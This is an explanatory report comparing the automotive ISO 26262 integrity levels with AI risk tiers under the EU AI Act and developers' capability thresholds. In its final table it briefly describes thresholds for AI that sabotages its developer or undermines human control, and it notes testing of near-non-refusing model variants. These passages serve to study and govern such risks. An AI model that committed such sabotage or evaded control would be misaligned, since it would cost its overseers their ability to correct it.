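# Automotive safety integrity levels as a model for AI risk tiers

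## What is an automotive integrity level, and how is one assigned?

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) is a rating from A (lowest) to D (highest) that engineers give to the ways a car's electronics could hurt people. The rating comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's international standard for functional safety, the field concerned with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For each dangerous malfunction, engineers assess how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and how likely the people involved are to avert the harm in time. These assessments determine the level, which sets how strict the rest of the safety work must be.

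As in the car industry, regulators and developers now sort AI systems by danger to decide what safety work is required. The European Union's AI Act puts AI systems into categories and attaches legal duties to some of them, and several developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified ability. Car makers have used one shared standard for this since 2011, so their method is an obvious place to look for lessons. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) already made the connection, describing the integrity levels of cars, aircraft and military equipment as part of an argument about how to test AI.

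In this report, a risk tier is any category of AI systems or models to which a law or a company attaches defined duties or safeguards, however the categories are drawn. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks, and other firms can build it into many products, so its maker does not decide how it will be used. The automotive method, by contrast, was developed around products like power-steering controllers, which do one job in one kind of machine.

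### Where the levels came from

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) presents ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic and programmable systems. Engineers use IEC 61508 for expensive installations that exist in small numbers, such as nuclear plants and drilling platforms. It has its own Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), each of which is a target failure rate. Software certified to SIL 3 for continuous operation must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in ten million per hour, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*.

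An ASIL instead starts with the harm that would follow if the system failed. IEC 61508 also distinguishes risk reduction from integrity, the probability that a safety system performs its function when needed. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 combines the two in a single letter. This is one reason ASILs do not convert neatly into SILs.

The first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011 and covered passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes. The second edition, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles and kept the rating scheme. ISO has since marked that edition for revision.

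### From the item to the hazardous event

Engineers begin by describing the item, which is the system or group of systems that provides some function of the vehicle. They write down what it does and where it ends. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that the item defines where ISO 26262 applies. The description is important because the standard deals with malfunctions, which are departures from what the item is meant to do.

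Engineers next list the possible malfunctions. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) mentions brainstorming, failure analysis, quality records and field studies as typical ways of finding them. The engineers then consider each malfunction in different driving situations. They rate the hazardous event, meaning a hazard combined with a situation, because steering that turns by itself is far more dangerous on a motorway than in a parking bay.

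Analysts set the level for the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes. The level determines how good the protection has to be, so counting that protection when setting the level would be circular.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event is classified in three ways. Severity (S) is the extent of the possible injury. Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability (C) is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. This usually means the driver, but the definition quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) covers everyone involved and allows for help from external measures. Schildbach assumes an average driver in suitable condition with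 ordinary training.

Severity is measured on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 0 (no injury) through 3 (serious) and 5 (critical) to 6 (untreatable or fatal). *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the thresholds from the standard. The exposure frequencies come from *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021). The 90% line between C2 and C3 comes from Electronic Design and from *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018). Electronic Design also reports that neighbouring classes of exposure and of controllability differ by an order of magnitude, which gives the values for E2 and C1.

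| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries: under 10% chance of any injury | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries: over 10% chance of AIS 1–6 | Very low: less than once a year for most drivers | Simply controllable: about 99% of people avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable: over 10% chance of AIS 3–6 | Low: a few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | Normally controllable: 90% or more avoid it |
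| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries: over 10% chance of AIS 5–6 | Medium: once a month or more, or 1–10% of driving time | Difficult or impossible to control: fewer than 90% avoid it |
| 4 | (no such class) | High: almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

These yardsticks are guidance and leave much to the analyst's judgment. Electronic Design notes that it is unclear which drivers make up the 90%, and that black ice on a bridge poses a different risk in Florida than in Manitoba. Krisper considers the worst ambiguity to be in exposure, which an analyst may rate by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts. A manoeuvre that takes a few seconds but occurs on almost every trip is E4 by frequency and about E2 by duration.

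Severity ratings are also open to interpretation. Ellims and Monkhouse, engineers at a maker of in-wheel electric motors, could not tell from the standard whether to rate the typical accident or the worst one. Injuries of grade 5 or 6 occur in fewer than 10% of all road accidents, so an analyst who averaged over accidents might never assign S3. An analyst who rated the worst case would assign S3 to nearly every fault that affects a moving car. In practice, analysts tend to choose a specific crash, such as a side impact that crushes the passenger compartment, and rate that.

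Controllability is the one class that engineers can sometimes measure directly. When an in-wheel motor fails, the car pulls to one side. Ellims and Monkhouse provoked such faults in a test vehicle and timed the driver's steering correction in 89 runs. The times were broadly within half a second, fast enough to be a reflex. The published braking reaction times they collected range from 0.32 seconds to more than four. So whether drivers cope depends heavily on whether the fault triggers a response they have already learned, and engineers can infer little about one fault from a result for another.

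When an analyst is in doubt, the 2018 edition calls for the higher class. To help analysts, the German car industry association publishes a catalogue of driving situations with their exposure classes.

### The lookup table

Once the three classes are assigned, the engineer reads the level from a table, which requires no further judgement. QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary quality processes are enough.

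| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach gives a rule that reproduces the table exactly by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything less means QM. If any of the three is zero, the result is QM, so S3/E4/C0 gets no ASIL even though its numbers add up to 7. Of the 36 combinations in the table, one is D, three are C, six are B, eight are A and eighteen are QM. Half of the combinations therefore carry no requirements from the standard, and only events at the maximum on every scale are assigned D.

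Adding class numbers makes sense because the exposure and controllability classes are roughly logarithmic, so adding them approximates multiplying probabilities. Once a malfunction has occurred, the relevant product is the share of driving time spent in the dangerous situation times the share of drivers who fail to cope. This product can be as high as 1 for E4 with C3, and as high as 0.1 for E4 with C2 or E3 with C3. Each further point off the sum lowers the maximum by another factor of ten. A rare event that is very hard to control (E2, C3) therefore ranks the same as a common one that is easy to control (E4, C1).

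Severity is added in the same sum, so raising it by one class has the same effect as making the harm ten times more likely. This equivalence is a judgement about how much worse a likely death is than a severe injury, and it does not follow from the injury thresholds. Anyone who uses the table accepts that judgement.

Krisper objects to the whole procedure, arguing that ranks do not support arithmetic, and the objection has some force here. For example, of two potentially fatal malfunctions, one might be dangerous in situations that fill 95% of driving time, with 9% of drivers failing to control it. The other might be dangerous 11% of the time, with 11% of drivers failing. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 0.086 for the first and 0.012 for the second, so the first is about seven times as risky. But the first is rated S3/E4/C2, which is ASIL C, while the second is rated S3/E4/C3,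 which is the stricter ASIL D. Inversions like this arise near class boundaries, where the rating also matters financially, since Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort.

An ASIL is only as good as the three classes behind it. For example, *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models perform this kind of analysis, compared the models with a simple set of rules: S3 if the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, E4 for city streets and highways, E3 for parking, and one step less in bad weather or poor visibility. It used the same fixed mapping from classes to ASIL for both the rules and the models. The rules captured exposure poorly.

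### A worked case: electric power steering

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a complete example in 2018. Becker and colleagues applied the 2011 edition to a generic electric power-steering system, in which a motor adds torque to the driver's own. The system could also adjust the steering without driver input and turn the rear wheels.

The first step was to set the boundary of the item, which ran from the steering wheel to the road wheels and included the sensors, motors and control unit in between. It excluded worn tyres, faults in other systems that send steering requests, and any case of two faults at once.

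The team then listed 27 functions, from sensing the driver's torque to locking the wheel when the car is off. They applied seven guidewords to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. A guideword can have more than one reading, so sensing torque at the steering wheel had nine possible malfunctions. Eight were hazardous. For example, the motor may steer the car the wrong way if the sensor registers torque in the wrong direction. The exception was the sensor sampling more often than it needs to, which has no effect. Across all 27 functions, the team identified 150 malfunctions, 91 of which could lead to a hazard at the level of the whole vehicle.

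Those 91 came down to very few distinct outcomes. The guideword exercise yielded six vehicle-level hazards. A second method, based on unsafe commands rather than failed functions, yielded seven, and an example in an industry guide (SAE J2980) added three. Most of these described the same vehicle behaviour in different words, so the team merged them into four.

To rate the four hazards, the team described driving situations using seven variables: speed, traffic, visibility, pedestrians, type of road, road condition and manoeuvre. Combining every state of every variable would give 1,800 situations, many of them absurd. The team used 26, some of them deliberately broad, such as entering or leaving a ramp at medium speed in any traffic or weather.

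How broadly an analyst defines a situation affects its rating. Suppose a situation takes up 12% of driving time and so rates E4. If the analyst splits it into two situations of 6% each, both events rate E3 and drop a level, although the car hasn't changed. Ellims and Monkhouse call this "salami slicing". They also show why some slicing is legitimate, because it would be odd to rate the danger to cyclists on a motorway as though cyclists were always there.

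For each hazard, the team kept the highest level it reached in any situation, as the standard requires, and wrote a safety goal to match.

| Hazard | ASIL | Safety goal: the system is to… |
|---|---|---|
| The car moves sideways or rotates when it should not | D | prevent unintended self-steering in any direction |
| The car turns less than the driver or another system commands | C | provide the correct level of steering assistance |
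| Power assistance disappears without warning | B | prevent the unintended loss of assistance |
| Badly positioned rear wheels drag and dull the car's response | A | prevent rear-wheel drag |

For unintended sideways motion, the team considered a car that hits another vehicle or a barrier while travelling at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, on a good road with good visibility. They rated it S3 because such a crash carries more than a 10% chance of critical or fatal injury, E4 because people spend over 10% of their driving time in that situation, and C3 because the driver would find the car very difficult to control. These ratings add up to 10, so the level is D.

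For insufficient turning, the team considered a car at 40 to 100 km/h on a country road in heavy traffic, again ending in a collision. Severity was again S3 and exposure E4. But the car is slower and the steering still partly works, so the team judged the event normally controllable and chose C2. The sum is 9, which gives level C. Both events can kill and both arise in everyday driving, so their levels differ only because of the team's estimate of whether the driver could still avoid the collision.

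This pattern is common for systems that act whenever the car is moving. Ellims and Monkhouse argue that crash physics determines severity and driving patterns determine exposure, so controllability is the main thing a designer can influence. Controllability is also the class that depends most on having a capable human in the loop. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the 2018 edition still classifies controllability by the chance that a human driver can intervene, and that this measure does not directly apply to a car without one.

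Controllability also changed which cases each safety goal covered. The hazard of unintended motion included three kinds of case: the system steers with no command, steers against the driver, or responds to the driver with too much assistance. Becker and colleagues put the first two under the ASIL D goal. They moved the third to the ASIL C goal because they assumed that a driver who has started a turn, and whose car is responding, has a better chance of correcting the steering.

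### What carries the level, and what stays out of it

An ASIL belongs to a hazardous event and to the safety goal meant to prevent it, though industry usage often blurs this. *Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)*, a paper by engineers at the steering supplier JTEKT, describes ASIL D as the level that power steering needs. This is reasonable shorthand because each requirement takes on the highest ASIL of the goals it serves, and hardware and software inherit their levels from those requirements. But the NHTSA study found four goals at four different levels in one steering system. A car as a whole has no ASIL, and "ASIL D steering" means steering with at least one goal at that level.

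An ASIL reflects the risk posed by a component's failure, not the component's capability. A stronger motor or a more sophisticated controller gets a higher ASIL only if its failure would do more harm, in more common situations, or with less chance of recovery. The level also depends on the rest of the car. Becker and colleagues rated the loss of power assistance at B on the assumption that the driver can still steer by hand through the mechanical column. In a car with the same electronics but no column, the same failure would leave the driver with no other way to steer.

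Writing a safety goal correctly may matter more than assigning it the right ASIL. Ellims and Monkhouse conclude that an error in the ASIL is irrelevant if the safety goals are wrong, because a strict process can only find errors that somebody has already described.

The rating does not include the probability of the malfunction itself. Exposure, which is easily confused with that probability, measures how much time cars spend in a situation, such as driving at motorway speed in heavy traffic, whether or not anything is wrong with the steering. All three classes assume that the failure has occurred. Some practitioners find it wasteful to ignore how likely the failure is. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) reports ASIL C ratings that came mostly from high exposure, but argues that the triggering events were very rare and that the high level would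 raise testing and development costs.

That complaint is partly fair. Cars seldom travel fast on city streets, and an analyst can describe the situation more narrowly to reflect that. But the level sets how hard engineers must work to make a failure rare. Letting them lower it by predicting that failures will be rare would defeat its purpose, because they would have less reason to do the work. Engineers consider failure rates later, through hardware targets that depend on the level.

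The omission also has a practical reason. Hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can estimate in advance. Software errors, Schildbach notes, are usually systematic, meaning that somebody specified the wrong behaviour or made a mistake in the code. The rating takes place before anyone has written the code, when there is no failure rate to look up.

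## Do the EU AI Act's categories rate risk?

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) starts from the same idea as the automotive method, defining risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators judged in advance which uses of AI were dangerous enough to regulate and listed them, so a company mostly has to check whether its system is on a list. A regulator could instead use the definition to build a rating scheme, with one scale for probability, another for severity, and a table to combine them.

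### How the Act sorts AI

| Category | What puts AI there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A described practice, such as social scoring or inferring employees' emotions | A ban, with some exceptions |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | A safety role in a regulated product (Annex I) or a listed use (Annex III) | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security |
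| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Certain functions, such as conversing with people or generating realistic images | Disclosure or marking |
| Everything else | Absence from the lists | Voluntary codes, plus a general duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| General-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55) | Generality, and for stricter duties "systemic risk" | Documentation, and for systemic risk also testing, mitigation, incident reporting and security |

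*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts three risk levels: unacceptable, high and minimal. Many summaries add a "limited risk" level between high and minimal for the transparency duties. The three-level count fits the law better, because a chatbot that interviews job applicants can have both transparency duties and high-risk duties.

The categories also reflect factors other than danger. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in the workplace, but allows the same technology there for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the intrusion may be just as excessive in the permitted case, and that the purpose justifies the lower category. They read the whole Act as weighing potential harm against the system's purpose, and then the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. Assigning an ASIL involves neither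 comparison. Unintended steering gets the same level regardless of how useful the steering function is or how much the safety work costs.

### High risk because of the product

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must be covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which apply to goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that the product meets the rules.

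A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The failure test is the closest the Act comes to automotive hazard analysis. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. AI that only schedules the heating isn't a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

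As in automotive risk analysis, the analyst asks what would happen if the component failed, but only to decide whether it counts as a safety component. A possible explosion and a possible minor injury both make the AI a safety component, and the test has no classes for how often the dangerous situation arises. Any finer grading comes from the product laws, and the European Commission notes that the Act leaves their risk classes unchanged.

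### High risk because of the use

Annex III covers AI outside regulated products. It names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specified uses within each area count as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

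A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, as its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) describes it in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a web page for providers, offers a "quick classification checklist" whose first question is whether the product is an AI system. The procedure has no equivalent of the three classes that a car engineer must assign.

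ASILs and the AI Act differ most in how they treat human control. In the power-steering example, the engineers rated one hazard ASIL C instead of D because they estimated that most drivers could still avoid a collision. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the Annex III list, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Article 14 instead requires human oversight for systems classified as high-risk.

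A general-purpose system such as a chatbot is hard to classify this way, since its provider may not have any particular use in mind. The Commission's draft guidelines would therefore classify it by how the provider presents it. If the provider's documents describe the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

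### Where case-by-case judgement returns

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system off the high-risk list although its use appears in Annex III. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission explains with examples:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Software may sort school applications by the grade applied for, but not by how promising the applicants look.
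- It improves the result of a finished human activity. A tool may flag contradictions in a completed decision, but not propose a substantially different one.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A tool may point out anomalies in a teacher's grading, provided that a person properly reviews them before any grade changes.
- It prepares for an assessment. A tool may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but not recommend an outcome for the case.

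None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. For instance, software that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions might meet the third condition, but it stays high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

All four conditions concern how much the AI influences a decision, not how likely the decision is to hurt someone or how severe the harm would be. The provider makes the assessment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database.

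Gasiola and colleagues describe the exemption as a concrete risk assessment, in which a low probability of harm can remove a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission instead treats the four conditions as the only grounds for exemption, and allows no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. The text supports the Commission's reading, because Article 6(3) sets out the general test and then makes it apply where one of the conditions holds. On this reading, a recruitment tool that met none of the conditions would still be high-risk, even if its provider could prove that it almost never harmed anyone.

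The Commission would also assess connected tools together. A company could not split a hiring system into a sorter, a summariser and a ranker and exempt each part if together they influenced who got the job. The same would apply to AI agents that work together. Car engineers face a similar problem when driving situations are divided too finely, known as "salami slicing", and their main safeguard is the analyst's judgement.

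### The criteria for changing the list

The Act comes closest to the ingredients of an ASIL in Article 7, which governs changes to Annex III. The Commission may add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the systems already listed. It must consider eleven criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* reproduces in full. The automotive comparisons in this table are approximate.

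| Article 7(2) criterion | Nearest automotive idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Intended purpose | Description of the item | The provider's stated purpose, with no list of malfunctions |
| (b) Extent of actual or likely use | Exposure (E) | Counts how widely people use the system, not how often a failure would be dangerous |
| (c) Nature and amount of data, especially sensitive data | None | Bears on privacy, which ASILs do not cover |
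| (d) Autonomy, and whether a human can override | Controllability (C) | Does not ask what share of people would succeed in time |
| (e) Harm already caused, or serious concerns about it | None | A record of past harm, whereas an ASIL assumes the failure and leaves out its probability |
| (f) Intensity of harm and number of people affected | Severity (S) | Automotive classes grade injuries and do not count victims |
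| (g) Dependence on the outcome, without a real chance to opt out | Controllability | Concerns escape from a decision, not reaction to a fault |
| (h) Imbalance of power, or vulnerability | Partly controllability, partly severity | ASIL analysis usually assumes an average driver |
| (i) Whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse | Partly controllability, partly severity | Concerns repair after the event |
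| (j) Size and likelihood of benefits | None | ASILs ignore benefits |
| (k) Redress and prevention under existing law | Loosely, external measures that help avoid harm | Legal protection in place of physical protection |

The Act's criteria include counterparts to severity, exposure and controllability, and several others cover things that car engineers can ignore. For example, a decision to refuse someone welfare benefits might exploit an imbalance of power, which a steering fault does not do. The applicant also can't avoid the refusal by reacting quickly.

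Reversibility may affect the Commission's decisions less than its place among the criteria suggests. Under criterion (i), the Commission may not treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. These same harms can put a use on the high-risk list, so in most cases the question of reversibility is settled in advance.

Article 7 has no scale for its criteria. It does not specify how many users make use extensive, what separates moderate from intense harm, or how to combine the criteria. In the ASIL table, one class less of exposure cancels out one class more of severity, and anyone can dispute that trade-off because it is visible. Suppose the Commission were comparing two tools. Millions of people use the first, which occasionally causes modest harm, and a few border posts use the second to make life-changing decisions. Two officials could agree on every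 fact about both tools and still rank them differently, without either making an error.

The Commission has to compare a new use with systems already on the list, but nobody has published risk ratings for those systems, so it has no number to match. The Act also doesn't specify whether a new use must be as risky as the least risky entry or a typical one. The Commission cannot add a use outside the eight listed areas, however dangerous it is, unless the Parliament and Council change the law.

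### One set of duties instead of four levels

ISO 26262 has four levels above ordinary quality management. The Act has essentially one full set of high-risk duties, which applies to software that grades exams as well as to software that controls an electricity supply. Borderline classifications therefore matter much more under the Act. Car engineers who move a borderline case from level D to C still have to meet level C, while an AI provider that moves out of the high-risk category avoids nearly all of the requirements.

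Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks of their own system and reduce them to an acceptable level. Probability and severity therefore affect how a provider meets its duties, but they do not change the system's category. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently fall within the scheme for outside assessors.

The Act also adjusts some of the work to the size of the company, whereas an ASIL adjusts it to the hazard. Article 17 has always made quality management proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a specific mention of smaller companies. Small firms must still keep the rigour needed to comply.

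### General-purpose models: compute as a stand-in

Annex III classifies AI systems by intended use, so legislators needed another basis for sorting general-purpose models, which other firms can build into almost anything. All providers of these models have duties such as technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and to large-scale effects on the EU market or on society. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out ways to comply.

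The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 9.6 × 10^24 operations on 16 trillion tokens and about 1.02 × 10^25 on 17 trillion. Only the model trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, though the two might be hard to tell apart in use.

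The threshold is only a presumption. A provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the line. For such designations, Annex XIII supplies these criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
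- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which counts as high from 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The last two items loosely resemble exposure, since they indicate how many people a fault could reach. Autonomy has some bearing on controllability. But nothing in the annex grades the harm, and most of it describes how large or capable a model is, whereas an ASIL depends on the consequences of failure. Training compute is practical because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But it measures risk only indirectly, as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger.

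### Fixed lists against calculated ratings

The main argument for lists is legal certainty. A provider can find out before launch what the law requires, and the European Commission expects a classification to have the same effect in every member state. Two competent teams applying ISO 26262 are more likely to disagree about exposure or controllability than about whether a product selects job applicants.

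Lists are also harder to manipulate than numbers. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers are allowed to choose how to calculate their risk. A provider could report the probability that a single conversation causes harm, which is tiny, instead of the probability that some conversation does so within a year, which may be high. It could also collect little data, observe no harm and estimate the probability at zero. The EU has never published a method that would rule out such choices.

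Providers can still manipulate their classification under a list, however, because they write the description of the intended purpose. Disputes are then about wording instead of numbers, which is probably easier for an authority to police, since it can compare the description with the company's advertising.

The third argument concerns what the Act protects. Engineers can place a broken leg on an injury scale, but no similar scale exists for unfair treatment or a loss of free expression. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts sometimes do set a sum, as in a case cited by Gasiola and colleagues in which an EU court awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. But a regulator can learn little from one person's award about how a system affects a democracy.

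They think scoring and fundamental rights are compatible, because a regulator can rank interferences by seriousness without putting a monetary value on them. Courts already do something like this when they decide which of two rights should prevail. The argument is persuasive for ranking, but it would not support an ASIL-style table, because such a table relies on roughly tenfold steps between classes and a ranking of rights violations gives only their order.

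Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act puts severity first. Article 5 bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with some exceptions, even if a particular use would rarely cause harm. Multiplying probability by severity could rate the same practice as low risk. The ASIL table, for example, assigns no ASIL to a fault that could kill if the situation is very rare and nine in ten drivers would cope with it. Where a harm is so serious that people think causing it crosses a moral limit, the Act's approach seems more defensible. It is less helpful for choosing among the many systems that fall short of such a limit.

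A drawback of lists is that their boundaries follow legal descriptions, which can separate similar risks. The Act's list includes pricing life or health insurance for individuals, but not pricing car insurance. According to the European Commission, an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering under its own legal obligations falls outside the law-enforcement entry. The same work on behalf of the police could fall inside it. That distinction may be sensible, given the powers of the police, but it doesn't measure how often the software accuses innocent people.

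Lists can also cover too much. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council conceded this for products, writing that the old definition of a safety component risked extending the high-risk category further than a risk-based approach could justify.

The Act is risk-based in that judgements about risk shaped its categories, but it does not rate the risk of each individual system. A system's category is weak evidence of how dangerous it is compared with another system.

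### What changed in 2026, and where cars stand

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for Annex III uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are therefore still largely untested in practice.

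The amendments changed the product route but left Annex III, the Article 6(3) exemptions, the Article 7 criteria, the compute presumption and Annex XIII as they were. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also no longer qualifies through this route if it needs outside assessment solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Both changes bring the product route slightly closer to hazard analysis by tying it more firmly to physical harm.

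The European Parliament and Council also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They still allow the sale of an image generator that was not designed to produce such material but foreseeably could, if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against doing so. Car engineers, by contrast, set an ASIL without taking such safeguards into account.

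Cars are largely outside the Act's direct high-risk duties. Before a manufacturer can sell a new vehicle model in the EU, an authority must approve it under type-approval law, which is listed in Section B of Annex I. For Section B products, Article 2(2) applies the classification rule and a few other provisions, but not the main requirements. An AI driving function can thus be classified as high-risk while its maker answers to vehicle regulators. Shahlaei and Berente (2024), in *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations*, trace the Act's approach to safety components to earlier product law, including the rules on type approval and general vehicle safety. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B as well. The European Parliament and Council expect the separate laws for these products to eventually include equivalent requirements.

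## How do developers' capability thresholds work, and how have they held up?

The European Union uses training compute as a rough guide to what a general-purpose model can do, while the companies that build the most advanced models try to test for dangerous abilities directly. In a published policy, a developer describes such an ability, for example helping a novice make a biological weapon. This description is a capability threshold. The developer promises that if a model reaches the threshold, stronger safeguards will be in place before the company releases the model or, in some cases, develops it further.

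Companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but legislators have since built on them in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### From a described ability to a safeguard

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first chooses which abilities to track. It must be able to measure the ability, and there must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

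Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it fixed in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals, and gives it the best available tools. Car engineers similarly don't count an item's own safety mechanisms when they set an ASIL. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

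The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper evidence such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and how well each safeguard works. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

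### The current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds. OpenAI has two in each area it tracks, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines an equivalent, the critical capability level. The table summarises version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and the third version of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025.

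| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without a human | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
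| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Substantially accelerates progress, or could replace any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
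| AI acting against its developer | Has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | No threshold, but under study | Exploratory levels for models that could undermine human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

The companies disagree about which dangers to include. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm, and Google DeepMind added manipulation five months later. Two teams of car engineers might rate a steering fault differently, but neither could leave steering out of the analysis just because the team preferred to handle it under another policy.

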